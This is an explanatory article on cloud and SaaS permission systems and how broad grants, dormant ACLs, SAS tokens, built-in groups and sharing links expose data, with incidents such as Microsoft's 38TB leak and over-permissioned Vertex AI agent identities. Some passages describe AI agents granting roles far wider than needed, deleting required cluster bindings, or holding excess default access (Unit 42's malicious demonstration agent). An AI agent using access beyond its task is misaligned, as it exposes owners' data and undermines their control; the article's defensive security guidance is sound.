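The switch makes 4,612 files public. None of these are press photos, which become public only when the engineer adds the new policy. The buckets payroll-archive and scans stay closed because each has another override of its own, but their public grants remain. Turning on ACLs for scans next year would expose its 50 files.

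An engineer who checked beforehand could have missed the customer exports, because the calls that read an ACL return the permissions S3 is enforcing, which can differ from those it has stored. While IgnorePublicAcls is on, these calls show no public access for any of the 12 files. AWS describes no such substitution for bucket policies, so reading the policies on old-website and partner-feed should reveal the grants to everyone. The company can deal with hidden public ACLs without seeing them by turning ACLs off on the bucket that holds the 12 files, provided nobody relies on ACLs there for legitimate access.

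The engineer could have published the photos without exposing anything else. S3's rules allow this order of work:

1. Turn on all four settings for each of the other five buckets.
2. For the account, turn off only BlockPublicPolicy and RestrictPublicBuckets. The two ACL settings can stay on, because the photos will be public through a policy.
3. Add the public policy to press-photos.
4. Turn BlockPublicPolicy back on for the account. It rejects new public policies but leaves existing ones alone.

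RestrictPublicBuckets has to stay off for the account as long as the photos are public. A company that doesn't want to depend on five separate bucket settings could put its public files in their own account.

Narrow permissions don't prevent the mistake either, because AWS requires the same permission to delete a Block Public Access setting as to create one. An agent authorised to turn the block on everywhere can also turn it off.

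### Google Cloud Storage

Google Cloud Storage also has two permission systems. Identity and Access Management (IAM) grants roles on a whole bucket or project, while ACLs can grant access to single objects. A user needs permission from only one of them, so an object with a strict ACL can still be public through an IAM role on its bucket.

Turning on uniform bucket-level access disables the ACLs in a bucket, so only IAM controls access. Google Cloud recommends it to prevent accidental exposure through ACLs. The setting itself only removes access, but restoring what people lost can expose more objects than before. Suppose a consultant could read 3 of a bucket's 500 objects through ACLs. After the change she can read none, so an administrator gives her the equivalent IAM role on the bucket, and she can now read all 500. Google Cloud warns about this and suggests sorting objects into separate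 buckets according to who needs them.

An administrator can turn off uniform bucket-level access in Google Cloud Storage within 90 days of turning it on. Google Cloud then restores the objects' old ACLs. Objects added while the setting was on receive the bucket's default ACL, so if that default gives everyone access, files that never had an ACL become public. After 90 consecutive days, the setting is permanent and the old ACLs can't be restored.

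Uniform access doesn't stop somebody from making the bucket public through IAM. Google Cloud's *Public access prevention* describes a separate setting that does. It blocks all access that depends on allUsers or allAuthenticatedUsers, built-in groups that include people outside the organisation. Attempts to add either group to an access rule fail, and existing grants remain stored but have no effect. If the setting stops applying, those grants expose the data again.

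Dormant public grants can build up while public access prevention is on. If a bucket's default ACL includes allUsers, uploads still succeed, and each new object gets a public ACL that public access prevention overrides. A team could add files to such a bucket for years without any of them being public, then expose them all by removing the setting. Removing it can also expose an object with no public ACL if the bucket has a public IAM grant.

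The levels also combine differently from those in S3. A Google bucket's own setting is either "enforced" or "inherited", with no value for "off". An inherited setting comes from the project or, if the project has none, from the folder that contains it, and then from the organisation. A project set to False therefore overrides an organisation-wide True, whereas S3 would apply the stricter setting. Google Cloud recommends this kind of exception for public websites, but it removes the protection from every bucket in the project that isn't set to "enforced". Putting the website bucket in its own project limits the exception to that bucket.

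Google's audit logs don't track access to public objects. After an accidental exposure, a company can find out who downloaded what only if it had already set up the separate usage logs.

### Azure Blob Storage

In Microsoft's Azure, a storage account holds containers, the equivalent of buckets, which hold files called blobs. An individual blob has no setting that makes it public or private. According to a September 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*, public access depends on a switch for the whole storage account and an access level for each container.

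The container's level can be Private, Blob or Container. At the Blob level, anyone who has a file's address can read it, but they can't list the files. At the Container level, they can do both. Moving a container of 300 invoices from Blob to Container adds one triple to the public's access, (anyone, list, container). This doesn't make any more files readable, but a stranger can now look up the addresses instead of having to guess them. The Blob level is weak protection for files with names like invoice-0001.pdf, which are easy to guess.

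When the account's switch is off, it overrides the access level of every container, and nobody can make a container public. Microsoft's table of the combinations implies that a container already set to Blob or Container becomes public again when someone turns the switch back on. Microsoft correctly says that allowing anonymous access for the account exposes nothing until a user also configures a container, but someone may have done that years ago. Making every container private as well as turning the switch off, as Microsoft advises, removes these dormant settings. Microsoft also recommends moving containers that must be public into separate storage accounts.

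The switch has one exception. A special container called $web, which holds static websites, is always public.

Testing for exposure while signed in can also mislead. If a request includes credentials, Azure ignores the anonymous setting and authorizes the request using those credentials alone. A signed-in employee with no role on a container could get an error for a file that anyone can download without signing in, so the test has to come from a client that isn't signed in.

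### Signed links and the 38-terabyte exposure

None of these settings blocks access through links that carry their own permission. In Azure, a shared access signature (SAS) is a token, usually part of a web address, that specifies the storage resources it covers, the allowed actions and the expiry date. Anyone who holds it gets that access without signing in. Turning off anonymous access doesn't block these requests, because Azure treats a request with a valid token as authorised. Google's signed URLs also work when public access prevention is on.

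Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds of SAS token. A user delegation SAS depends on a Microsoft sign-in and works only for blob storage. A service SAS covers resources in one storage service, and its creator can tie it to a stored access policy, an Azure rule that an administrator can later change or withdraw. An account SAS can cover several services and every container in the account. Its creator signs it with the account key, a master credential, and can't tie it to a stored access policy.

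In 2023 an account SAS token exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private data. Microsoft's AI researchers had published image-recognition models through a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with instructions to download the files from an Azure address. The token in that address covered the entire storage account. Wiz, the cloud-security company that found the exposure, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account also held backups of two employees' computers, which included passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

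The token also allowed full control, so a stranger could have deleted or replaced files. The models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them and infected the computers of people who followed the instructions.

The researchers first put a token in the repository in July 2020, set to expire in October 2021. The day after it expired, they extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) stated that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft's scanner had found the link earlier, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

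The storage account would have looked private to an administrator. The browser signs an account SAS on the user's computer, so Azure has no record that the token exists. Logs can show a token's use only if the company has turned them on, and an unused token never appears in them. Revoking one account SAS means replacing the key that signed it, which also breaks every other token signed with that key. Microsoft mentions finer control over revocation in its article on the incident, but according to its documentation, that control depends on stored access policies, which don't work with an account SAS.

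Wiz recommended keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, so that an overly broad token exposes only material meant for sharing. For temporary sharing, it suggested a user delegation SAS, which lasts at most seven days. Either measure would have prevented most of the harm here. Trend Micro later described another overly permissive token at Microsoft, in addition to the one in the 2023 case.

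### How many buckets are public

No public directory lists every bucket, so researchers have to find buckets before they can test them. *Stratosphere* (2023) found 2.1 million buckets, of which 173,000 (about 8 per cent) let anyone list their files. The researchers collected details of up to 100,000 files in each public bucket and ran a tool that looks for sensitive data. It flagged 10.6 per cent of the public buckets, or roughly 18,000. The files included 14,400 private cryptographic keys and 683,000 database dumps. One travel agency's bucket exposed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports.

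In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) searched exposed files for a narrower kind of leak, namely passwords, access keys and other secrets. They covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider. In a conference talk on the study, El Yadmani reported about half a million exposed buckets and 215 leaks of credentials that were still valid, affecting 160 organisations. The team contacted all 160 organisations. Almost 100 acted, according to *Mopping up after leaky buckets*, published by El Yadmani's company, Modat.

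*Stratosphere* counted files of a sensitive type, while El Yadmani and colleagues counted only credentials that worked, so the difference between 18,000 buckets and a few hundred doesn't show that risk fell. Many of the buckets in both studies may be public on purpose. A scan from outside also can't detect dormant grants or a token like the one in the Microsoft case, because those buckets look closed.

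Owners can't rely on the provider to warn them either. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), researchers set up 232 decoy buckets over eight months, and AWS notified them about only four that were exposing sensitive data.

The providers have since made accidental exposure harder for new storage. When AWS launched Block Public Access, all four settings were on automatically only for buckets created through its website, not for those created by scripts. AWS's *Learn how to use two important Amazon S3 security-features* states that since April 2023 every new bucket has had Block Public Access on and ACLs off. Azure's account-level switch originally allowed public containers, according to Microsoft's *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts* (2020). Cloudaware, a cloud-management company, now lists that switch as off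 by default.

These defaults don't restrict existing storage. To expose a new S3 bucket through a policy, someone has to turn off its block and then add a public grant. An older bucket may already have the grant and no block of its own, so a single change to the account's settings could expose it.

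## Roles granted high in a cloud or cluster hierarchy

A company's cloud account usually holds virtual machines, databases and message queues as well as stored files, and administrators control access to them mainly through roles. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, a role assignment consists of a principal, a role and a scope, which is the set of resources the grant applies to. Administrators usually set the scope by picking a point in a tree of resources, such as a project, and the platform applies the role to everything beneath it.

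### Two multipliers

How much a role grant exposes depends on how many actions the role bundles and how many resources lie beneath the point of the grant. For one person with no earlier access, and a role whose actions all apply to the same type of resource,

new triples = actions in the role × resources beneath the grant

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need. It gives the example of a program that only requests predictions from a machine-learning model. A custom role with that single permission lets the program do its job without letting it control the endpoint, the address where the model runs.

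A custom role does not limit how many resources a grant covers. If an administrator grants the prediction role on a whole project, the program can call every endpoint in that project.

### Google Cloud: grants add up on the way down

Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* describes four levels: an organisation, folders, projects, and single resources such as buckets or virtual machines. Administrators can set an allow policy, which is a list of role grants, at each level. The policy that applies to a resource *x* is the union of its own grants and those from above:

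effective(*x*) = own(*x*) ∪ effective(parent of *x*)

As in Google Drive, a grant lower in the tree can add to inherited access but can't reduce it. Someone granted a role on a project that lets them administer virtual machines can administer every machine in that project, regardless of each machine's allow policy.

To take inherited access away, an administrator needs a deny policy, which Google Cloud checks before any allow policy. In an example from Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, the group eng should be able to create and delete service account keys, which programs use to sign in, in every project in the Engineering folder except example-prod. The administrator first attaches a deny policy to example-prod, then grants eng the role on the folder. If the role were granted first, engineers could create production keys before the deny policy was attached, and the policy would not cancel those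 keys.

The deny policy can also exempt a smaller group, eng-prod. Adding an engineer to eng-prod then gives that person control of the production keys, even if eng-prod has no role anywhere. An agent that looked up the group's roles would find none and might conclude that adding someone to it was harmless.

Google Cloud deny policies attach only to an organisation, a folder or a project, so an administrator can't put one on a single bucket. They can also block only some permissions.

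Unlike role grants, an organisation policy, which restricts how people may configure resources, by default replaces its parent's when set on a lower resource. The public access prevention setting on Google's storage buckets works this way. An administrator who expects role grants to do the same will wrongly assume that a restrictive set of grants on a project replaces a generous one on the folder above it.

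### One bucket and a folder of ninety

Lena, an analyst, needs to read the files in a bucket called sales-reports. The bucket's project holds 6 buckets and belongs to a folder whose 14 projects hold 90 buckets in total. An agent grants Lena a storage-reader role on the folder instead of on the bucket. The role has two permissions, one to list a bucket's files and one to read them.

If each bucket counts as one resource, Lena needed 1 × 2 = 2 triples and received 90 × 2 = 180. The table includes a second role that can also add and delete files.

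| Where the agent grants the role | Buckets covered | Reader role (2 actions) | Role that can also add and delete (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The bucket's project | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| The folder | 90 | 180 | 360 |

The reader role on the folder opens 89 buckets that Lena doesn't need to see, while the stronger role, which can delete files, affects only the sales-reports bucket. A reviewer who judges the request by the role alone would probably prefer "reader". But the broader grant isn't necessarily worse, since deleting the sales reports could do more damage than reading 89 buckets of public brochures.

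The mistake is also hard to notice afterwards. Lena is listed in the folder's policy but not in the policies on the 14 projects and 90 buckets. Users can see inherited policies in Google Cloud only if they have permission to view the parent's policy, so the manager of a payroll project in the same folder may be unable to find out why Lena can read the project's files. Someone with the necessary rights can list all the allow and deny policies that affect a project by running `gcloud beta projects get-ancestors-iam-policy` with the `--include-deny` flag.

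Deny policies are a poor fix here. Attaching one to each of the other 13 projects would block Lena's access to 84 buckets, provided Google Cloud supports denying both permissions, but she would still have access to 5 buckets in her own project that she doesn't need. It is simpler to grant the role on sales-reports and then delete the grant on the folder.

Google Cloud's recommendations can conflict in such cases. It recommends the smallest scope that meets the need, but it also recommends granting a role on a folder when somebody needs it across several projects. If Lena needed the role on 3 of the folder's 14 projects, a folder grant would also give it to her on the other 11. Three project grants would be safer, though a folder grant would make sense if she needed everything in the folder.

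### Azure: a shorter address means a wider grant

Azure's four levels are the management group, the subscription, the resource group and the resource. Lower levels inherit roles from higher ones, as Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* explains. In command-line tools, the caller gives the scope as a path:

```
/subscriptions/{id}/resourceGroups/pharma-sales
```

In Microsoft's example, the Marketing group has the Contributor role on a resource group and can create or manage any resource in it, but nothing outside it. If a script assigning this role drops the last two parts of the resource group's path, the remaining path identifies the whole subscription. The request is still valid, and it lets Marketing manage every resource group in the subscription.

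Microsoft suggests finding a resource's path either by opening the resource's properties or by temporarily assigning a role on the resource and listing the assignment to see its scope. An agent should open the properties, because assigning a role makes a real grant that the agent might forget to remove.

Azure adds roles together, as Google Cloud does. Membership also passes through nested groups: if the Interns group belongs to Marketing, the interns get Marketing's roles. Azure has deny assignments too, and checks them before roles.

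Some Azure roles allow all actions with a wildcard and then list exceptions under "NotActions". These exceptions remove actions from that role's own permissions but don't deny them, so a second role can still grant them.

An administrator who lists a resource's role assignments from the command line can miss the inherited ones. Microsoft's *az role assignment* includes assignments from parent scopes only when an option is turned on, and it is off by default. If all of a resource group's users get their access from the subscription, the default list could be empty.

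### AWS: policies at the top only set limits

In AWS, a company groups its accounts into an organisation, and administrators can attach service control policies (SCPs) to the whole organisation, to groups of accounts or to single accounts. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies never grant access. They set the most that users and roles in the accounts can do, and somebody still has to grant the permissions separately. Roughly,

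effective access = what the limits allow ∩ what other policies grant

A service control policy (SCP) that allows every action on every service gives no access to a user without other permissions. Every level above an account must allow an action before anyone in the account can use it, so a block at the top still applies even if the account's administrator grants full access.

Under this design, an SCP can't cause the mistake in Lena's case, but broad grants are still possible inside an account. A user's own policy can use a wildcard to cover all of the account's buckets, much as a grant on a Google Cloud project covers every bucket in the project.

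Removing a limit can give people access without any new grant, as deleting a denial can in S3. Turning off SCPs for the organisation detaches all of them. Turning them on again restores only a default policy that allows everything, so an administrator has to reattach the old policies.

SCPs also have no effect on users in the organisation's management account, or on outsiders who get access through a bucket policy.

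### Kubernetes: the binding sets the scope

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Administrators divide the cluster into namespaces, often one for each team or application. The programs run in units called pods, and Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes separate objects for listing permissions and for granting them. A Role lists permissions for one namespace, while a ClusterRole is a list that any namespace can use. A RoleBinding grants access within one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants it across the cluster.

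The binding therefore determines whether a clusterRole applies in one namespace or across the cluster. In the documentation's example, the ClusterRole secret-reader allows reading Secrets. A RoleBinding in the namespace "development" grants it to Dave for that namespace only. A ClusterRoleBinding grants the same ClusterRole to the group "manager", whose members can read Secrets in every namespace. In a cluster of 20 namespaces with 15 Secrets each, Dave can read 15 Secrets and each manager can read 300.

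The two commands look very similar:

```
kubectl create rolebinding myapp-view --clusterrole=view \
  --serviceaccount=acme:myapp --namespace=acme
kubectl create clusterrolebinding myapp-view --clusterrole=view \
  --serviceaccount=acme:myapp
```

The first lets the program myapp view most objects in the namespace acme, and the second lets it view them in every namespace. Even the cluster-admin role gives control of only one namespace when an administrator grants it through a RoleBinding.

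Kubernetes has no deny rules for roles, so an administrator can't make a cluster-wide grant and then exclude one namespace. But it lets a user bind a role only if they already have all its permissions at the same scope, or have a special permission called "bind". The second command would therefore fail for an agent with full control of one namespace and no other rights, but succeed for one running as a cluster administrator.

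Leaving out a field can also widen access. A rule can name particular Secrets in its `resourceNames` list, but if that list is missing or empty, the rule applies to every Secret in its scope.

### Roles that change after people receive them

To switch an existing binding to another role, someone has to delete it and create a new one, which gives them a reason to check that everyone listed in the binding should have the new role. A role's permissions can still change while the binding stays in place.

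An aggregated ClusterRole collects its permissions from other ClusterRoles that carry a certain label. The standard view, edit and admin roles all work this way. Suppose a team adds a new type of object called CronTab to its cluster, and an administrator creates a ClusterRole with the label for view that allows reading CronTabs. Kubernetes adds this permission to the view role, and everyone who already has that role can read CronTabs wherever their binding applies. If 30 people have the view role across the whole cluster, all 30 gain access even though the administrator didn't edit any of their bindings.

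Restarting the cluster's API server can also restore access, because each time the server starts, it puts back any permissions missing from the default roles and any principals missing from their default bindings. If an administrator removes a default permission to tighten security, the next restart restores it unless they have turned off automatic updates for that role.

### Permissions that give more than their names suggest

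Permission to list files in Azure storage shows their names and addresses. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* (last modified in January 2026) explains that permission to list Secrets also reveals the contents of every Secret, because the reply to a list request includes them. The "watch" permission, which reports changes, reveals the contents too.

Permission to create pods goes further. A pod can load Secrets and stored data from its namespace, so a person who can start a pod can use one to read them. The pod can also run as any service account in that namespace, with all of that account's access. For a person *p* who can create pods in a namespace *n*, a cautious count is

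access(*p*) = direct access of *p* ∪ resources that pods in *n* can load ∪ access of every service account in *n*

Suppose an administrator lets a backup program's service account in the namespace "billing" read Secrets in all 20 of the cluster's namespaces. Tom then receives the edit role in billing, which lets him create pods. His RoleBinding names only billing, but he can start a pod that runs as the backup account and reads all 300 Secrets in the cluster. Comparing Tom's own permissions before and after the grant would miss almost all of this access.

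The standard view role leaves out Secrets because they can contain service account credentials, which would let the role's holder act as those accounts. The edit role can't view or change roles, but its holder can still use any service account in the namespace.

A person with the "get" permission on `nodes/proxy` can run commands in every pod on a machine, and these commands bypass the cluster's audit log. This may be the most misleading permission, because "get" normally means reading. A tool that classifies permissions by their verbs would label it read-only.

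Kubernetes recommends separate namespaces for programs that need different levels of trust, because the boundaries inside a namespace are weak. Separate namespaces would help in Tom's case only if the administrator moved the backup account out of the billing namespace.

### Catalogues, schemas and tables

Data platforms also have hierarchies. In Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing data, catalogues contain schemas, which contain tables. According to Databricks' *Unity Catalog permissions model concepts*, a privilege granted on a catalogue or schema applies to all the tables inside it, including any created later.

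Reading a table requires three privileges: USE CATALOG on its catalogue, USE SCHEMA on its schema, and SELECT on the table. A person can hold any of them directly or inherit it from above. This command supplies all three for every table in the sales catalogue:

```
GRANT USE CATALOG, USE SCHEMA, SELECT ON CATALOG sales TO finance_team;
```

The extra privileges let the owners of catalogues and schemas control access to their contents. A table's owner can grant SELECT to a colleague, but the colleague also needs the other two privileges to read the table.

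Roles granted high in the hierarchy can also hide the effect of a later grant. Suppose an analyst has USE CATALOG and SELECT on the whole sales catalogue, but USE SCHEMA only on "stores". Another schema, "refunds", holds 60 tables that the analyst can't read. If someone grants the analyst USE SCHEMA on refunds, perhaps to let them read one table, all 60 become readable. The same grant to a colleague without SELECT wouldn't make any of the tables readable.

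Unlike privileges granted lower in this tree, most privileges granted on the metastore don't pass down to the catalogues and schemas inside it. These privileges control actions such as creating a catalogue. The exception is READ METADATA, which lets its holder read descriptions of every object in the metastore without either USE privilege.

A list of grants also doesn't show everyone who can read the data. A table's owner has every ordinary privilege on it, but Databricks doesn't record those privileges as grants, so `SHOW GRANTS` doesn't display them. People who have the MANAGE privilege but not SELECT can grant themselves SELECT.

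### A broad grant that came with an AI agent

Customers can run AI agents on Agent Engine, a service in Google's Vertex AI. In 2026, security researchers found that an agent there could read far more of a customer's data than its task might require. The customer didn't have to grant a role, because Google supplied the agent's identity and permissions by default.

That identity was a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages to let one of its services use a customer's resources. *Double Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the identity's default permissions allowed it to list all the storage buckets in the customer's project, and to list and read the files in them. If the agent needed documents from one of 6 buckets in the project, its identity could read the other 5 as well.

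The identity could also download private software images belonging to Google. Its OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a credential can be used with, were broad and covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive. However, an agent also needed separate permission to read data in those services, which Google did not grant by default. The finding therefore shows access to the project's storage, but not to employees' email.

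Unit 42 demonstrated this with an agent it had built to be malicious, and did not report any theft of customers' data. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for securing AI agents. But agents not built to be malicious had the same excess access, and one that followed a mistaken instruction could have used it.

Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process that Unit 42 had used, and confirmed that the identity couldn't alter Google's production images. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had already reported in *Double Agent* in January that users with few permissions could gain those of Vertex AI's service agents. Google responded then that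 the services were working as intended, according to BeyondMachines' *Google Vertex AI Flaws Allow Low-Privileged Users to Hijack Service Agents*.

The platform is now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. For customers who use service accounts, Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still lists two choices, the default service agent and a custom account. Customers who keep the default should check its current permissions. The page's command for finding an agent's roles reads only the project's policy, so it would miss a role granted on the folder above the project or on a single bucket.

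Google also offers a narrower option, in preview, that gives each agent its own identity. By default, that identity can use AI models and the agent's own logs, sessions and memories, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. An administrator has to grant access to other data, and can also set a principal access boundary, which confines the agent to a chosen area, such as a folder, whatever roles it receives.

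The same guide shows how to grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation with one command. Google suggests this for common needs such as logging, and separate grants to individual agents for sensitive data. The guide's sample deny policy needs correcting before use. Its comment says it stops agents from creating or deleting buckets, but it lists permissions for creating roles and deleting buckets, so it would not stop agents from creating buckets.

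## Built-in groups and links that admit more people than their names suggest

The platform decides who belongs to a built-in group, and the group's name can be misleading. An administrator who grants access to "authenticated users" may mean colleagues, but on several platforms the group includes anyone with a free account.

The memberships in the table come from Google Cloud's *IAM principals* and *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview*, and Microsoft's SharePoint documentation. GKE is Google's managed Kubernetes service.

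| Group | Likely reading | Actual members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| allUsers (Google Cloud) | All users in the company | Anyone on the internet, signed in or not | Google Cloud |
| allAuthenticatedUsers (Google Cloud) | Colleagues who have signed in | Anyone signed in with a Google account, including personal Gmail accounts, and all service accounts | Google Cloud |
| Authenticated Users (Amazon S3) | Users in the company's AWS account | Users of any AWS account in the world | AWS |
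| system:authenticated (GKE) | People and programs registered with the cluster | Anyone signed in with a Google account | Google Cloud |
| Everyone (Microsoft 365) | All staff, or anybody at all | The organisation's users, plus guests if an administrator has allowed it | Microsoft |
| All Authenticated Users (Microsoft 365) | Anybody with a Microsoft account | The same as Everyone, with a separate setting for guests | Microsoft |
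| Everyone except external users (Microsoft 365) | Employees | Every user added to the organisation | Microsoft |

Some built-in groups are as narrow as their names suggest. S3's Log Delivery group, for example, exists so that AWS can write access logs to a bucket.

### Anyone who can sign in

Google Cloud's allAuthenticatedUsers group admits anyone signed in to a Google account. Since anyone can create an account, this keeps out very few people who want access. Deny policies don't support the group, so an administrator can't cancel a grant to the group by denying it higher in the resource hierarchy. They can deny allUsers instead, but that also blocks the company's own staff unless the policy exempts them.

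A grant to Google Cloud's allAuthenticatedUsers group may even leave out the people it was meant for. Some companies let staff sign in to Google Cloud through an outside system, which gives them what Google calls federated identities. The summary table in Google Cloud's *IAM principals* includes these identities in the group, but the detailed description on the same page excludes them. If the description is right, the grant could admit every Gmail user and none of these employees.

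In Google Cloud, a grant to a domain can also admit people with email addresses at other domains, because Google identifies a domain's members by the customer account they belong to. If a company of 2,000 people buys a firm of 40 and adds the firm's domain, smallfirm.com, to its Google account as a secondary domain, a grant to smallfirm.com admits all 2,040 people.

In Amazon S3, the Authenticated Users group can get access only through an ACL, so the risk is mainly in older buckets, where ACLs may still be enabled. AWS warns most strongly against giving the All Users group write access, because strangers could then store files in the bucket at the owner's expense.

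### Kubernetes clusters open to any Google account

Kubernetes puts every user and program that signs in into the group system:authenticated. According to Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, Amazon's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services let only defined identities sign in, while Google's service, GKE, accepts any Google account. An administrator who moves a cluster to GKE and keeps a role binding for this group could give that role's permissions to millions more people.

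In January 2024, Orca reported scanning about 250,000 GKE clusters for custom roles bound to this group. It found 1,300 potentially vulnerable clusters, or 0.5 per cent. In 108 of them, anyone with a Google account could take full control, list every Secret, or write and delete across the cluster. The audit log recorded such a user as a 21-digit number that only Google could match to an email address.

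Google treats the group's membership as intended behaviour but has restricted what administrators can do with it. GKE clusters from version 1.28 block administrators from giving the group the cluster-admin role. From version 1.30.1-gke.1283000, administrators can disable all custom bindings to the group, but this doesn't delete existing bindings. Google Cloud provides commands for finding and removing them.

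The search should still return three default bindings that the cluster needs to work properly: system:basic-user, system:discovery and system:public-info-viewer. An agent told to remove every binding to the built-in groups could delete these too and, in the worst case, make the cluster inaccessible.

### Guests and Microsoft's Everyone group

Until March 2018, the Everyone group in Microsoft 365 included outside guests. The rule came from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks, where Everyone also includes a guest account that is off by default. But Microsoft 365 automatically created a guest account when an employee shared a file with an outsider and required them to sign in. The guest could then open that file and everything else that anyone had shared with Everyone.

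On 23 March 2018, Microsoft changed the default for Everyone, All Authenticated Users and a third group, All Forms Users. Guests now see only what someone has shared with them directly or with a group they belong to. Administrators can restore the old behaviour with two commands:

```
Set-SPOTenant -ShowEveryoneClaim $true
Set-SPOTenant -ShowAllUsersClaim $true
```

The first command restores guests' membership of Everyone, and the second does the same for the other two groups. The word "Show" makes both sound like display settings. If a company has 300 guests and 2,000 files open to Everyone, the first command could create 600,000 new triples for reading, although it names no guest or file.

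Checking for this exposure can create it, because Microsoft's instructions for finding what all guests can read begin by turning guests' membership of the Everyone group back on, if it is off. The administrator then invites a test account from outside the company and signs in as that guest. While the setting is on, real guests have the same access as the test account, so the administrator should restore the earlier setting afterwards.

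### Everyone except external users

Microsoft automatically adds every new user in an organisation to "Everyone except external users". The group doesn't appear in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, where an administrator might look for its members.

A team site connected to a Microsoft 365 group can be Private or Public. Making it Public gives "Everyone except external users" permission to edit by default, and administrators can't change that default. If an owner in a company of 3,000 makes a ten-person team's site Public so that colleagues can read its handbook, the other 2,990 people can also edit it.

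These grants are also easy to overlook because SharePoint sends no invitation to the group's members, who might otherwise point out the mistake. According to Microsoft's *Users who are in the "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users" group*, this is true even if the person sharing chooses to email an invitation.

Microsoft (2026) introduced a report in August that lists the individual files and items in SharePoint and OneDrive that are open to "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users". Previously, administrators could identify only the sites where these groups had access. The report is for administrators who have SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of additional controls, and it doesn't change any permissions.

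### Links and their audiences

Sharing links can also admit more people than the sender expects. Keio University's *How to check shared files and shared folders* describes three settings in Google Drive. "Restricted" admits only people added by name. The organisation setting admits anyone with an account at the organisation, which at Keio includes students as well as staff. "Anyone with the link" admits anyone who has the address.

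Anyone who has an "anyone" link can use it without signing in. If Anna sends one to Tom and he forwards it to a competitor, the competitor can open the file. Stanford UIT's *Is Your Google Drive Sharing More Than You Realize?* warns that the owner won't know who is viewing the file, and that people often open up access for a temporary need and forget to remove it. An organisation link is safer to forward because outsiders can't use it, but it still works for any colleague who receives it.

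Whether outside users can open Microsoft's organisation links depends on whether the company has registered them as guests or members. In a forum post, *Make external (guest) users be able to use*, a developer reported that guests who opened such a link were told it was for internal users only. But a company that owns several Microsoft directories, perhaps after a merger, can copy users from one to another, and Microsoft registers the copied users as members by default unless they already had guest accounts.

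In Microsoft's example, when somebody at Fabrikam shares a file with "People in Fabrikam", the link also works for members copied from another company, Contoso. If Fabrikam has 500 employees and has copied in 2,000 people from Contoso, the link can work for 2,500 people. Microsoft acknowledges that the wording "might be counterintuitive". It is unclear from Microsoft's description of "Everyone except external users" whether these members count as external, so an administrator should test that group separately.

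Ordinary groups can admit outsiders as well. Since 26 May 2026, Google Drive has shown a "Shared externally" icon on a file if a group with access could include people from outside the organization. Kyoto University's *Regarding the Phenomenon Where the "Shared externally" Icon Is Displayed* told staff that they might see the icon on files that no outsider could open, because the university's groups allow external addresses. It makes sense to count people who could gain access later, but staff may stop paying attention to the icon if it appears on almost every file.

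### Accessible, findable and indexed

A file is accessible to someone if the service would let them open it. It is findable if they could realistically discover that it exists and where it is. It is indexed if a search engine has listed it. An "anyone" link immediately makes a file accessible to everyone on the internet, but strangers may not find it for years, if ever.

Ateam, a Japanese game developer, left files in Google Drive open to anyone with the link from March 2017 until November 2023. According to an article on the website of HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, the 1,369 files held personal information about 935,779 people, almost all of them customers. The information included names, email addresses and phone numbers. A stranger would have needed the exact address to open the files, which makes theft less likely. Ateam found no evidence that anyone had stolen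 the data, but that is weak reassurance when a service doesn't identify the people who use its links.

Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) reports that anyone with a link could edit 85 Google Docs belonging to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The documents contained training material for Meta, Google and xAI. Scale later stopped users from sharing its managed documents publicly.

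Malwarebytes also describes a Google Doc that did reach a search engine. A contractor for Pageloot, which makes QR codes, had saved login details for a test system in the document and opened it to anyone with the link. A Pageloot developer later typed the company's domain into Google, and the search box suggested what looked like a password. Google doesn't index such documents automatically, and nobody established how it found this one, though a link on any public web page could have been enough.

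### Shared chatbot conversations in search results

Many chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a copy of it at its own web address. In 2025 and 2026, conversations from three of these chatbots appeared in search results, each by a different route.

OpenAI let ChatGPT users make a shared chat "discoverable". It removed the option after reporters found thousands of these conversations on Google, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*. Fortune (2026) later put the number at almost 100,000. The users had chosen the option, but some may not have understood that it would let their chats appear in Google search results.

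Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, apparently had less warning. The share button automatically published their links on Grok's website, where search engines could find them. Fortune (2025) reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats, including medical questions and at least one password.

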